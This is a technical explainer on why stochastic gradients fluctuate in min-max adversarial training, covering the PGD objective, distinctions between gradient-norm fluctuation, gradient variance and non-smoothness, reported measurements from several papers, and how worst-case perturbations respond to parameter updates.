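# The causes and remedies of unstable stochastic gradients in min-max adversarial training

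## What is min-max adversarial training, and what does "unstable gradients" mean?

Adversarial training means training machine-learning models, chiefly neural networks, on inputs altered within a set limit to raise the model's error as far as possible. Researchers call these inputs adversarial examples. The usual purpose is security, because a network that classifies images well can fail on altered images that a person would still read correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits that was right on 99.2% of test images, but a single calculated change to the pixels cut that figure to 6.4%. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, describe adversarial training as the de facto approach to making models robust.

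### The objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the problem in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input such as an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, which training adjusts. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's output is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The perturbation $\delta$ is the change added to the input, and the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest size $\delta$ may have, measured by a chosen norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the usual choice for images, $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each pixel separately, while under the $\ell_2$ norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

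The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each example, the inner maximization looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimization then looks for parameters that keep the average of these worst cases low. The appeal of the formulation is the guarantee it would give: if the worst-case loss is close to zero, no perturbation within the radius can fool the model. (Generative adversarial networks are a different min-max problem, in which a network that produces fake samples and a network that tries to tell them from real ones train against each other, as *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) sets out.)

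For a neural network, neither half of the problem can be solved exactly in reasonable time, so training alternates between an approximate search for $\delta$ and a small change to $\theta$.

### One iteration, step by step

The usual search method is projected gradient ascent. It is abbreviated PGD, with the D for "descent", because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. One full iteration runs as follows.

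1. Draw a small random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, pick a random starting $\delta$ inside the radius.
3. With $\theta$ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move $\delta$ a short distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm only the sign of the gradient counts, so every pixel moves by exactly $\alpha$, up or down.
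4. If $\delta$ has left the permitted region, bring it back to the nearest point inside. This is the projection. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times.
5. With $\delta$ now fixed, compute the gradient of the loss at $x+\delta$ with respect to $\theta$, average it over the batch, and move $\theta$ one step downhill.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and seven ascent steps of size 2. A pixel whose original value is 100 must stay between 92 and 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive, meaning that a brighter pixel would raise the loss. The first step takes it to 107. The second would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. Every other pixel goes through the same process at the same time. The parameters are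 updated once, after all seven steps. Each update therefore needs eight backward passes (the computations that produce gradients), whereas ordinary training needs one.

The parameter update treats $\delta$ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, justifies this. If the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient at a true maximizer gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Adversarial training of neural networks does not quite meet these conditions, because common components such as ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some points and PGD finds only approximate maximizers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both gaps and relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

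Versions of the loop differ in how they search for the perturbation. *An SDE Framework for Adversarial Training, with Convergence and Robustness Analysis* (Gu and Guo, 2021) starts the search from $\delta=0$ and shares one perturbation across the whole batch. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also covers methods that start from the perturbation found for the same example in the previous epoch (one pass through the training data). When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image, the maxima they reached had very similar loss values but lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. So even with fixed parameters, changing the starting point can produce a quite different perturbation that is almost equally harmful.

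The standard procedure uses each perturbation for one update and then discards it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 128 the parameters change about 390 times before the same image is used again and gets a new $\delta$.

### Robustness to attack, or accuracy on clean data

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. In language models, adversarial training can instead improve performance on unaltered text. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) reported in *FreeLB* that perturbations during training raised the score of BERT-base, a widely used language model,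 from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that use ordinary, unattacked text.

Much of the work on language therefore has another aim, and often another objective. Adversarial regularization keeps the ordinary loss on clean data and adds a penalty for how much a worst-case perturbation alters the model's output. Words are discrete, so one cannot nudge them slightly, and the perturbation goes instead into the embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents each word. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH*, write the objective for classification and translation as

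$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i,\theta),y_i\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i,\theta)\,\|\,f(x_i+\delta_i,\theta)\big)$$

where $f$ gives the model's predicted probabilities, $\ell$ is the loss on the task and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If a model gives two classes 90% and 10% on the clean sentence but 60% and 40% on the perturbed one, the divergence is about 0.23. If the perturbation changes nothing, it is zero.

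The penalty doesn't depend on the correct label $y$. It is zero whenever the model makes the same prediction on both versions of a sentence, even a wrong one, so it encourages smooth predictions, and only the first term trains the model to be correct. The search for $\delta$ has to start from a little random noise, because at $\delta=0$ the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so a search that started there would never move.

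Zuo and colleagues insist that adversarial training and adversarial regularization are different concepts, because adversarial training is for defence whereas adversarial regularization is for smoothness. The two differ more in purpose than in formula. TRADES, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves et al., 2026) lists as an extension of adversarial training, combines clean and adversarial examples in the outer minimization and aims to make image classifiers robust. FreeLB perturbs inputs to raise the task loss itself, as adversarial training does, but aims for accuracy on clean text.

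Three methods from the language literature serve as the usual points of comparison:

- SMART, which Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) introduced in *SMART*, finds a perturbation by projected gradient ascent, penalizes the KL divergence it causes (summed in both directions), and adds a second penalty that keeps each update close to the previous model.
- R3F, from Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, keeps the two-way KL penalty but replaces the optimized perturbation with random noise.
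- FreeLB takes several ascent steps on the task loss, averages the parameter gradients computed along the way, and updates $\theta$ once with that average.

R3F has no inner maximization, so it needs only one backward pass per update, while SMART needs one plus the number of ascent steps. R3F is also a useful control because its perturbations do not depend on the parameters.

### Three things that go by the name of instability

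Computing the exact gradient would take a pass through the entire dataset for every update, so training relies on an estimate. The stochastic gradient is the average, over a random batch of $B$ examples, of the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$:

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

The gradient of the loss on a batch is a vector with one entry per parameter. Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures how steep the loss is on that batch. With plain gradient descent, doubling the norm doubles the length of the step.

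Zuo and colleagues object that these norms vary widely during training under adversarial regularization. They attribute this to recomputing the perturbations against parameters that keep changing. This is gradient-norm fluctuation, the change in the size of $g$ from one update to the next. A convenient summary is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the norm over a run divided by its mean. *OmniOpt* (2026), a benchmark of optimizers, uses it to grade the stability of language-model training.

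Gradient variance, by contrast, measures how much the gradients differ between examples at fixed parameters. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* (Dabouei, Taherkhani et al., 2022) bases it on the expected squared distance $\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i-\bar g\|^2$ between the gradient $g_i$ of a single example and the average gradient $\bar g$. A large value means that the examples' gradients point in conflicting directions, so a step along the average helps only some of them.

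One can be present when the other is entirely absent. For example, a model might have a single parameter, so that each gradient is one number, and a dataset of three examples that all go into every batch.

| | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run A:** gradients of the three examples | 2, 2, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Norm of the batch gradient | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Gradient variance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
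| **Run B:** gradients of the three examples | −4, 2, 8 | −4, 2, 8 | −4, 2, 8 |
| Norm of the batch gradient | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient variance | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In run A, the gradient norm quadruples and then falls back, giving a coefficient of variation of about 0.7, even though all the examples have identical gradients. In run B, the norm stays constant although the gradients differ between examples at every update.

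Real training draws a fresh batch at each step, which links the two quantities. For independently drawn examples, the expected squared distance between the batch gradient and the true gradient equals the gradient variance divided by the batch size (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*). With a variance of 24 and random batches of three, the batch gradient would typically differ from its mean of 2 by about 2.8. With batches of 128, it would differ by about 0.4. Disagreement among examples therefore makes the batch gradient fluctuate, most of all in small batches. But the norm can also swing because the average gradient has changed, as in run A, and larger batches would not prevent that.

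This distinction is easy to miss in the ARCH paper, where Zuo and colleagues write about the variance of the stochastic gradients and the variance of the gradient norms as if they were the same. They plot the norm over the course of training, which shows how it fluctuates but doesn't measure how much the gradients differ between examples at fixed parameters.

"Instability" can also mean a lack of smoothness, where the gradient changes abruptly although the parameters have barely moved. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate this with one parameter, one input $x=1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$. With a perturbation radius of 0.6, the input can range from 0.4 to 1.6. If $\theta$ is slightly above zero, the input that maximizes the loss is 1.6, and the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is close to 0.8. If $\theta$ is slightly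 below zero, the worst-case input is 0.4 and the gradient is close to 0.2. Even a tiny step across zero makes the gradient jump between these values, because the worst-case input switches from one end of its range to the other. Doubling the radius to 1.2 doubles the jump, which then runs from −0.1 to 1.1. Without any perturbation, the gradient would pass smoothly through 0.5. The gradient variance is zero throughout because there is only one example.

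For networks whose ordinary loss is smooth, Liu and colleagues prove a general bound on the difference between the gradients of the worst-case loss $\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon$ at two settings of the parameters:

$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla \mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| \;+\; 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

The constant $L_{\theta\theta}$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the parameters change with the input fixed, and $L_{\theta x}$ limits how fast it can change as the input changes. As the two parameter settings get closer, the first term shrinks to zero, but the second does not shrink, and it is larger when the perturbation radius is larger. This is a worst-case bound, so it does not establish how often the gradient jumps this much in an actual training run.

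The common way of measuring smoothness would not settle that either. Feng and Paudice, for example, compute sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss in the parameters, on fixed adversarial examples, because differentiating through the search for those examples would take too much computation. This measures the first term of the bound but not the jump in the perturbation.

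## How large are the swings, and how were they measured?

Zuo and colleagues base their objection on two plots of the stochastic gradient's norm during training. They trained translation models on two small datasets, with 161,000 German–English and 133,000 English–Vietnamese sentence pairs. Each plot compares SMART, which optimizes its perturbations; R3F, which uses random noise; and their own method, ARCH, which stores perturbations and reuses them for several epochs. They report that the norm fluctuates most under R3F, less under SMART and much less under ARCH.

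Neither the main text nor the appendix quantifies these differences, but the appendix does give the training conditions. Each batch held 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each perturbation had an $\ell_2$ length of at most 0.1 per sentence, found in three ascent steps. At 25 tokens per sentence, a batch would contain about 2,500 sentence pairs. Averaging over that many examples reduces sampling noise, but we can't tell by how much without the gradient variance. The models were trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. A jump in the raw gradient norm therefore doesn't lengthen the step proportionally, whereas it would with plain gradient descent.

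The main omission from the plots is a training run without perturbations. Zuo and colleagues trained a translation model this way and report its translation scores, but they compare gradient norms only among the three regularized methods. That comparison supports a claim about ARCH against SMART, but it doesn't show how much fluctuation the perturbations added.

Gradient norms can swing widely even without an adversary. *K2-V2* (2025), a technical report on a large language model, shows frequent spikes in the first half of pretraining, on top of a slow rise and fall in the norm. *CAST* (2026), which proposes a gradient-clipping method, counts a spike whenever the norm exceeds twice the median of the previous 100 steps. Over 4,500 steps of ordinary language-model pretraining, it reports one spike under the proposed method and 422 under another, while a third method produced a norm of 919 at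 one step. The coefficient of variation could also measure these swings. *OmniOpt* uses it to find runs that finish without diverging but whose norms vary widely. Either statistic would turn the translation curves into numbers that others could compare.

### The gradients of single examples

Dabouei and colleagues report figures for the gradients of individual images, before averaging over a batch. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 (8 on the 0–255 pixel scale). Over 100 epochs, they estimated the mean gradient norm $\mu=\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i\|$ and the gradient variance $\sigma^2$. Both were notably higher in adversarial training.

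They then varied the perturbation radius on CIFAR-10 and averaged both quantities over all epochs. Dividing the variance by the squared mean norm gives the last column here:

| Radius $\varepsilon$ (×1/255) | Mean norm $\mu$ | Variance $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2/\mu^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 118.1 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 118.7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6.09 | 121.8 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 7.73 | 141.7 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 10.04 | 185.2 | 1.8 |
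| 10 | 14.21 | 253.5 | 1.3 |

From no perturbation to the largest radius, the mean gradient norm rises 3.3-fold and the variance 2.1-fold. If every gradient had grown 3.3 times as long without changing direction, the variance would have risen about elevenfold. So "higher variance" is correct in absolute terms, but relative to the squared mean norm, the variance falls by a factor of five.

Dabouei and colleagues take high variance to mean conflicting gradients, but longer gradients have a higher variance even when they point the same way as before. What the figures do reveal is how evenly the norms are spread. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient, then

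$$\mathrm{Var}(\|g_i\|) \;=\; \sigma^2+\|\bar g\|^2-\mu^2 .$$

The length of $\bar g$ is between zero and $\mu$, so the variance of the norms is between $\sigma^2-\mu^2$ and $\sigma^2$. If we treat the averages over epochs as if they came from a single epoch, the standard deviation of the norms was at least 2.4 times their mean in ordinary training and at most about 1.1 times at the largest radius. This means that in ordinary training a few images have very large gradients and most have small ones, while at a large radius large gradients are common.

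Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, offer a partial explanation. They picked the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest training images of CIFAR-10 and trained networks at radii of 0, 2, 4 and 8. As a stand-in for the gradient norm they used the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. For easy images this distance stayed small at every radius, while for hard images it grew markedly with the radius. (The stand-in can never exceed $\sqrt2$, so it would miss any growth in the gradient that comes from the network's inner layers.)

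They also prove, for logistic regression under certain conditions, that perturbations widen the gap between the gradient norms of hard and easy examples. This is compatible with the more even spread in the table because the difference between two norms can grow while their ratio shrinks. In logistic regression, the gradient of an example is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose an easy example has a score of 5 and a hard one a score of 0.5, and the worst perturbation lowers each by 1. Then $1-p$ rises from 0.007 to 0.018 for the easy example and from 0.38 to 0.62 for the hard one. The gap widens from 0.37 to 0.60, but the hard example's gradient falls from 56 times the size of the easy one's to 35 times.

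The absolute variance still matters when the learning rate is fixed, because it sets the sampling noise in each batch. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) shows that in adversarial training, too, the variance of the batch gradient is the single-example variance divided by the batch size. With batches of 128, the figures of Dabouei and colleagues imply that the batch gradient typically differed from the true gradient by 0.96 in ordinary training and by 1.41 at the largest radius, a moderate increase of nearly half. Whether this increase harms training depends on the length of the true gradient. The mean norm of single-example gradients gives only an upper limit on that length, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel.

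Another caution about the table is that Dabouei and colleagues give one set of gradient figures for the two optimizers they used in this experiment. One was momentum SGD, which is stochastic gradient descent that adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. The other was ENGM, their own method, which limits each example's gradient.

### Early and late in training

The effect of the radius on gradient size changes during training, and an average over the whole run hides this. Liu and colleagues logged the norm of the batch gradient on CIFAR-10 for the first 2,000 and the last 2,000 updates, at radii of 0, 2, 4 and 8 (on the 0–255 scale). In the first 2,000 updates (about five epochs with batches of 128), a larger radius gave *smaller* gradients. The parameters also moved away from their starting values more slowly, and the error on adversarial examples fell more slowly. Liu and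 colleagues interpret this as the network being stuck on a plateau near its random starting point.

By the end of training, the order had reversed. The gradient was almost zero for ordinary training and increased with the radius for adversarial training. The plot's logarithmic axis runs from 0.001 to 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained model was still bouncing around the parameter space when training stopped.

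Liu and colleagues measured norms for each batch, so their data could show fluctuation from one update to the next. But they compare only typical levels and give no measure of spread. Typical levels don't establish instability, since a norm that stays at 0.5 is non-vanishing but steady. The late result fits the higher average norms that Dabouei and colleagues found. The early result does not conflict with them, because five epochs contribute little to an average over the whole run.

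Dabouei and colleagues also measured the gradients late in training, when they cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 75. In ordinary training, the mean norm of the gradients and their variance then dropped steeply, as one would expect of a model settling into a minimum. In adversarial training, the norm grew and the variance rose sharply.

Gradients can also rise late in training without an adversary. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) documents rising gradient norms in the ordinary training of language models and of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. The result of Dabouei and colleagues is informative because it includes a control. With the same schedule, the gradients fell in ordinary training and rose in adversarial training, on both datasets.

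The size of the gradients late in training also depends on the kind of perturbation. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) tracks the gradient norm over the last 1,173 batches of training on CIFAR-10, for perturbations limited in the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. An $\ell_1$ limit restricts the total size of all the pixel changes. The gradient norm was largest and had the highest variance for $\ell_1$ perturbations, and it was larger for $\ell_\infty$ than for $\ell_2$. These measurements record fluctuation between updates directly, but only for the network's last layer.

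Some studies track the curvature of the loss, which is related to its smoothness. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, estimated curvature and batch noise at each epoch and report that curvature keeps increasing as adversarial training continues after a cut in the learning rate. Feng and Paudice removed sampling noise by computing every update on the full training set. With a constant learning rate $\eta$, the sharpness of their adversarially trained networks first rose, then oscillated while trending downward. In ordinary training, sharpness hovered around $2/\eta$, the curvature beyond which a gradient step on a simple bowl-shaped loss overshoots and makes no progress.

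Feng and Paudice saw sharpness fall over time, while Xu and Zhang saw curvature grow. The learning rate may explain the difference, because lowering it allows training to remain stable at higher curvature. The more useful finding is that oscillations occurred without sampling noise, so the random choice of examples did not cause them. However, a curve of sharpness cannot substitute for a curve of gradient norms.

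### Spikes within a single epoch

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) examines individual updates most closely. The TRADES objective has the same form as the ARCH objective, with $\beta$ as the weight of the KL term, so this study comes closest to a second test of the translation result.

Li and colleagues call a training run unstable if the model's accuracy is at least eight percentage points higher under a 10-step PGD attack than under Square Attack. PGD follows gradients, while Square Attack uses only the model's outputs. They compared the two to detect gradient masking, which occurs when a network becomes so irregular around its inputs that gradient-based attacks fail to find harmful perturbations that do exist. This makes the model look more robust than it is.

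Two training runs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, used the same settings but different random seeds. The network from the regular run classified 24.4% of images correctly under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of four attacks that includes Square Attack. The network from the unstable run scored higher under PGD, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues then examined epoch 102 of an unstable run, when the masking began. For each of the epoch's 195 updates, they recorded the norm of the full gradient, the norms of its two parts (from the ordinary loss and from the KL term), and the cosine similarity between the gradients before and after the update. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In several batches, the norms of the full gradient and its KL part spiked and the cosine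 similarity dropped sharply, while the norm of the part from the ordinary loss remained fairly steady.

This record shows two kinds of instability. The spikes are fluctuations in the gradient norm, and the drop in similarity is a lack of smoothness, since one update was enough to change the gradient's direction. Separating the KL part locates the problem in the adversarial term, which the translation plots could not do without that separation. But the gradient used to define the similarity includes the search for the worst perturbation, so a change in direction combines the effects of the changed parameters and a new $\delta$. The evidence is also limited to one epoch of one run, chosen because it went wrong. A matching log from a regular run would show whether smaller spikes of the same kind are routine.

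The hyperparameters that affect masking give some further hints. With a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues counted this many unstable runs out of ten:

| Weight of the KL term, $\beta$ | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At $\beta=3$, larger batches removed the problem, as expected if sampling noise contributed to it. Lowering the learning rate also removed it. With batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05 and none at 0.01. The effect of $\beta$ is harder to reconcile with the spikes. If large gradients from the KL term caused the masking, more weight on that term should have made the problem worse, but it reduced it.

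The search objective also matters. Li and colleagues tested a variant of TRADES in which the search pushes the perturbed prediction away from the correct label instead of the clean prediction. They left the outer objective unchanged. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 14.7 points in unstable runs to 4.2, about the same as in regular runs, but accuracy on clean images was 50.3%, compared with 53.4% in regular runs. Adversarial weight perturbation, which flattens the loss by training against small harmful changes to the parameters, did not prevent instability in any of the twenty runs that used it, at $\beta=1$ and $\beta=3$.

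Some runs recovered without intervention. In one, accuracy on clean training images dipped at epoch 142 while the masking almost vanished, and the average gradient norm fell in the next epoch. Li and colleagues suggest that a difficult batch produced an unusually large step that moved the model out of a bad region. To provoke such steps, they added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever their measure of masking crossed a threshold. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, level with regular runs.

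### Language models

Researchers also apply adversarial training to large language models, mainly to stop them from producing harmful text under attack. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, 2024) introduced a method that perturbs the embeddings of a prompt, which takes far less computation than searching for harmful wordings. One loss trains the model to withstand these perturbations, and a second, on ordinary data, preserves its usefulness. In tests on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, the method substantially improved resistance to attacks made of real text.

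Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation further inside the model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports a setup that perturbs the embeddings and the activations at layers 8, 16 and 24, with the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length kept below 6. Each iteration takes 16 ascent steps to find the perturbation and four steps to update the parameters, and training lasts 500 steps. The parameter steps change only a set of small matrices added to the model.

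The main results for these methods concern robustness and usefulness, and there seems to be no published comparison of gradient norms like the one Zuo and colleagues made for translation. The older figures can't be applied here because a gradient norm depends partly on how many parameters are being trained. Dabouei and colleagues doubled their limit on each example's gradient when they moved from a network with 11.1 million parameters to one with 48.2 million, in line with the square root of the size. A norm of 10 in a small image classifier therefore doesn't indicate what is large in a model with billions of parameters, or in the few added matrices of a latent method. A relative measure such as the coefficient of variation would be easier to compare across models, but it would also need an ordinary fine-tuning run as a baseline.

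The question may matter more in newer methods. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) builds on embedding perturbations and gives more weight to the adversarial examples that are hardest for the model. In image classifiers, the gradients of such examples appear to grow most as the perturbation radius increases. If language models behave the same way, the reweighting would make a smaller number of examples dominate each batch, and the norm of the batch gradient would depend more on which examples the batch happened to contain.

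## How does the worst-case perturbation move when the parameters move?

Zuo and colleagues attribute the fluctuating gradients to perturbations that have to change with the parameters. Whether that is plausible depends on how far $\delta^*(\theta)$, the worst perturbation of one example at parameters $\theta$, moves when an update changes $\theta$ a little. In a linear model it can stay constant through many updates and then flip, while in a neural network it can also drift smoothly or jump to a distant point.

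### Linear models

Take a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$ from the sign of the total, $w\cdot x$. The weights $w$ are its parameters. The loss is high when $y\,w\cdot x$ is low, so the worst perturbation makes $y\,w\cdot\delta$ as negative as possible. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm each coordinate has its own limit, which gives

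$$\delta^*_j = -\varepsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j).$$

The worst-case perturbation depends on the weights only through their signs. With $y=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01, it is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The first two weights could grow tenfold without changing it. But if an update takes the third weight from 0.01 to −0.01, the third entry of the perturbation jumps from −0.1 to 0.1, the full width of its range. A change from 0.0001 to −0.0001 would have the same effect.

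The loss itself hardly changes at the flip, because a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to the total. The worst perturbation lowers $y\,w\cdot x$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Feng and Paudice use this to write the worst-case logistic loss of an example without any maximization:

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

The worst-case loss is continuous, but its derivative with respect to $w_j$ jumps when $w_j$ crosses zero. The derivative is $(1-p)(-y x_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j))$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label of the perturbed input. The jump is therefore $2\varepsilon(1-p)$, which is largest for the examples the model gets wrong. All examples share the same weight, so their derivatives jump at the same update and in the same direction, and averaging over a batch does not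 cancel the jumps.

With an $\ell_2$ limit, the worst-case perturbation of a linear classifier turns by the same angle as the weight vector instead of flipping. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses such models, whose worst perturbation lies along $w/\|w\|$. A step of a given length turns a short vector further than a long one, so the perturbation responds most when the weights are small. It has no defined direction at $w=0$, so Sabelli starts training from non-zero weights.

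Even with large weights, an $\ell_2$ perturbation can jump if two perturbations tie for worst. In least-squares regression, for example, the worst perturbation pushes the prediction further from its target. When the prediction is exactly right, pushing it up or down increases the loss equally, so $\delta^*$ reverses direction as the error changes sign. Zuo and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ limit in their translation experiments, so turning and ties are closer analogues for those experiments than the flip at a zero weight.

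### Smooth maxima

The loss of a neural network can have a peak strictly inside the permitted region. At the peak, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ is zero. A small change in the parameters tilts the loss there, and the peak moves to wherever the gradient is zero again. The implicit function theorem gives its speed:

$$\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}L\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}L$$

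The first factor is the inverse of the peak's curvature, and the second is how strongly a change in the parameters tilts the loss. The same tilt therefore moves a flat peak further than a sharp one. The formula requires the loss to curve downward in every direction around the peak, and it does not apply to coordinates at the edge of the permitted region. A pixel that has reached its limit stays there until its gradient changes sign, as in a linear model.

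A loss with one parameter and a one-dimensional perturbation shows what this movement does to training:

$$L(\theta,\delta)=\tfrac12 a\theta^2+b\theta\delta-\tfrac12 c\delta^2,\qquad a=1,\; b=3,\; c=1$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives $\delta^*=b\theta/c=3\theta$, so the worst-case perturbation moves three times as far as the parameter. Substituting $\delta^*$ back into the loss gives the worst-case loss $\phi(\theta)=5\theta^2$.

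At $\theta=1$ the worst perturbation is 3. An ordinary parameter update treats it as a constant and computes the gradient $a\theta+b\delta=1+9=10$. The derivative of $5\theta^2$ at $\theta=1$ is also 10, so ignoring the movement of $\delta^*$ has caused no error. The reason is the chain rule:

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta}\,\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}$$

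At a peak $\partial L/\partial\delta$ is zero, so the response of the perturbation drops out.

It does not drop out of the curvature. Suppose an update lowers $\theta$ from 1 to 0.9. If $\delta$ stays at 3, the gradient falls from 10 to 9.9. If a new search moves $\delta$ to 2.7, the gradient falls to 9. The curvature is therefore 1 with the perturbation fixed and 10 with the perturbation responding. In general,

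$$\nabla^2\phi=\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}L-\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}L\,\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}L\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}L,$$

which here is $a+b^2/c=1+9$. Because the loss curves downward in $\delta$, the extra term can only add curvature. In the example, the largest learning rate at which plain gradient descent remains stable falls from 2 to 0.2.

The usual measurements of curvature leave this term out. In the example, they would give a curvature of 1. Liu and colleagues estimated the 20 largest curvatures of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that they increased with the perturbation radius. According to Feng and Paudice, Liu and colleagues kept the adversarial examples fixed during these estimates. At a smooth maximum, any movement of the perturbation in response to the parameters would add to the curvature they measured.

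So far the quadratic example has had no perturbation radius. With $\varepsilon=1$, the perturbation follows $\theta$ only while $|\theta|$ is below $c/3$, and beyond that it stays at its limit. Making $c$ smaller flattens the peak:

| Flatness of the peak, $c$ | Range of $\theta$ over which $\delta^*$ moves | Curvature within that range | Change in gradient across it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 to 0.33 | 10 | 6.67 |
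| 0.1 | −0.033 to 0.033 | 91 | 6.07 |
| 0.01 | −0.0033 to 0.0033 | 901 | 6.01 |
| 0 | a single point | undefined | 6 |

The perturbation always moves from −1 to 1, but as the peak flattens, a smaller change in the parameter is enough to move it that far. In the last row it jumps, as it does in the linear classifier. Training takes steps of finite length, so the third row would be indistinguishable from the last unless the steps were shorter than about 0.007. Smooth movement and jumps therefore differ less in practice than in theory.

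### When perturbations tie

Danskin's theorem extends the chain-rule argument to perturbations at the edge of the permitted region. It requires a compact set of permitted perturbations (which any of the usual norm limits gives) and a loss whose gradient with respect to $\theta$ exists and is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$. If exactly one perturbation is worst at $\theta$, then

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*).$$

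If several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the worst-case loss may have no gradient. Danskin's theorem then gives only its rate of change in a chosen direction $h$, which is the largest value of $h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)$ among the tied perturbations.

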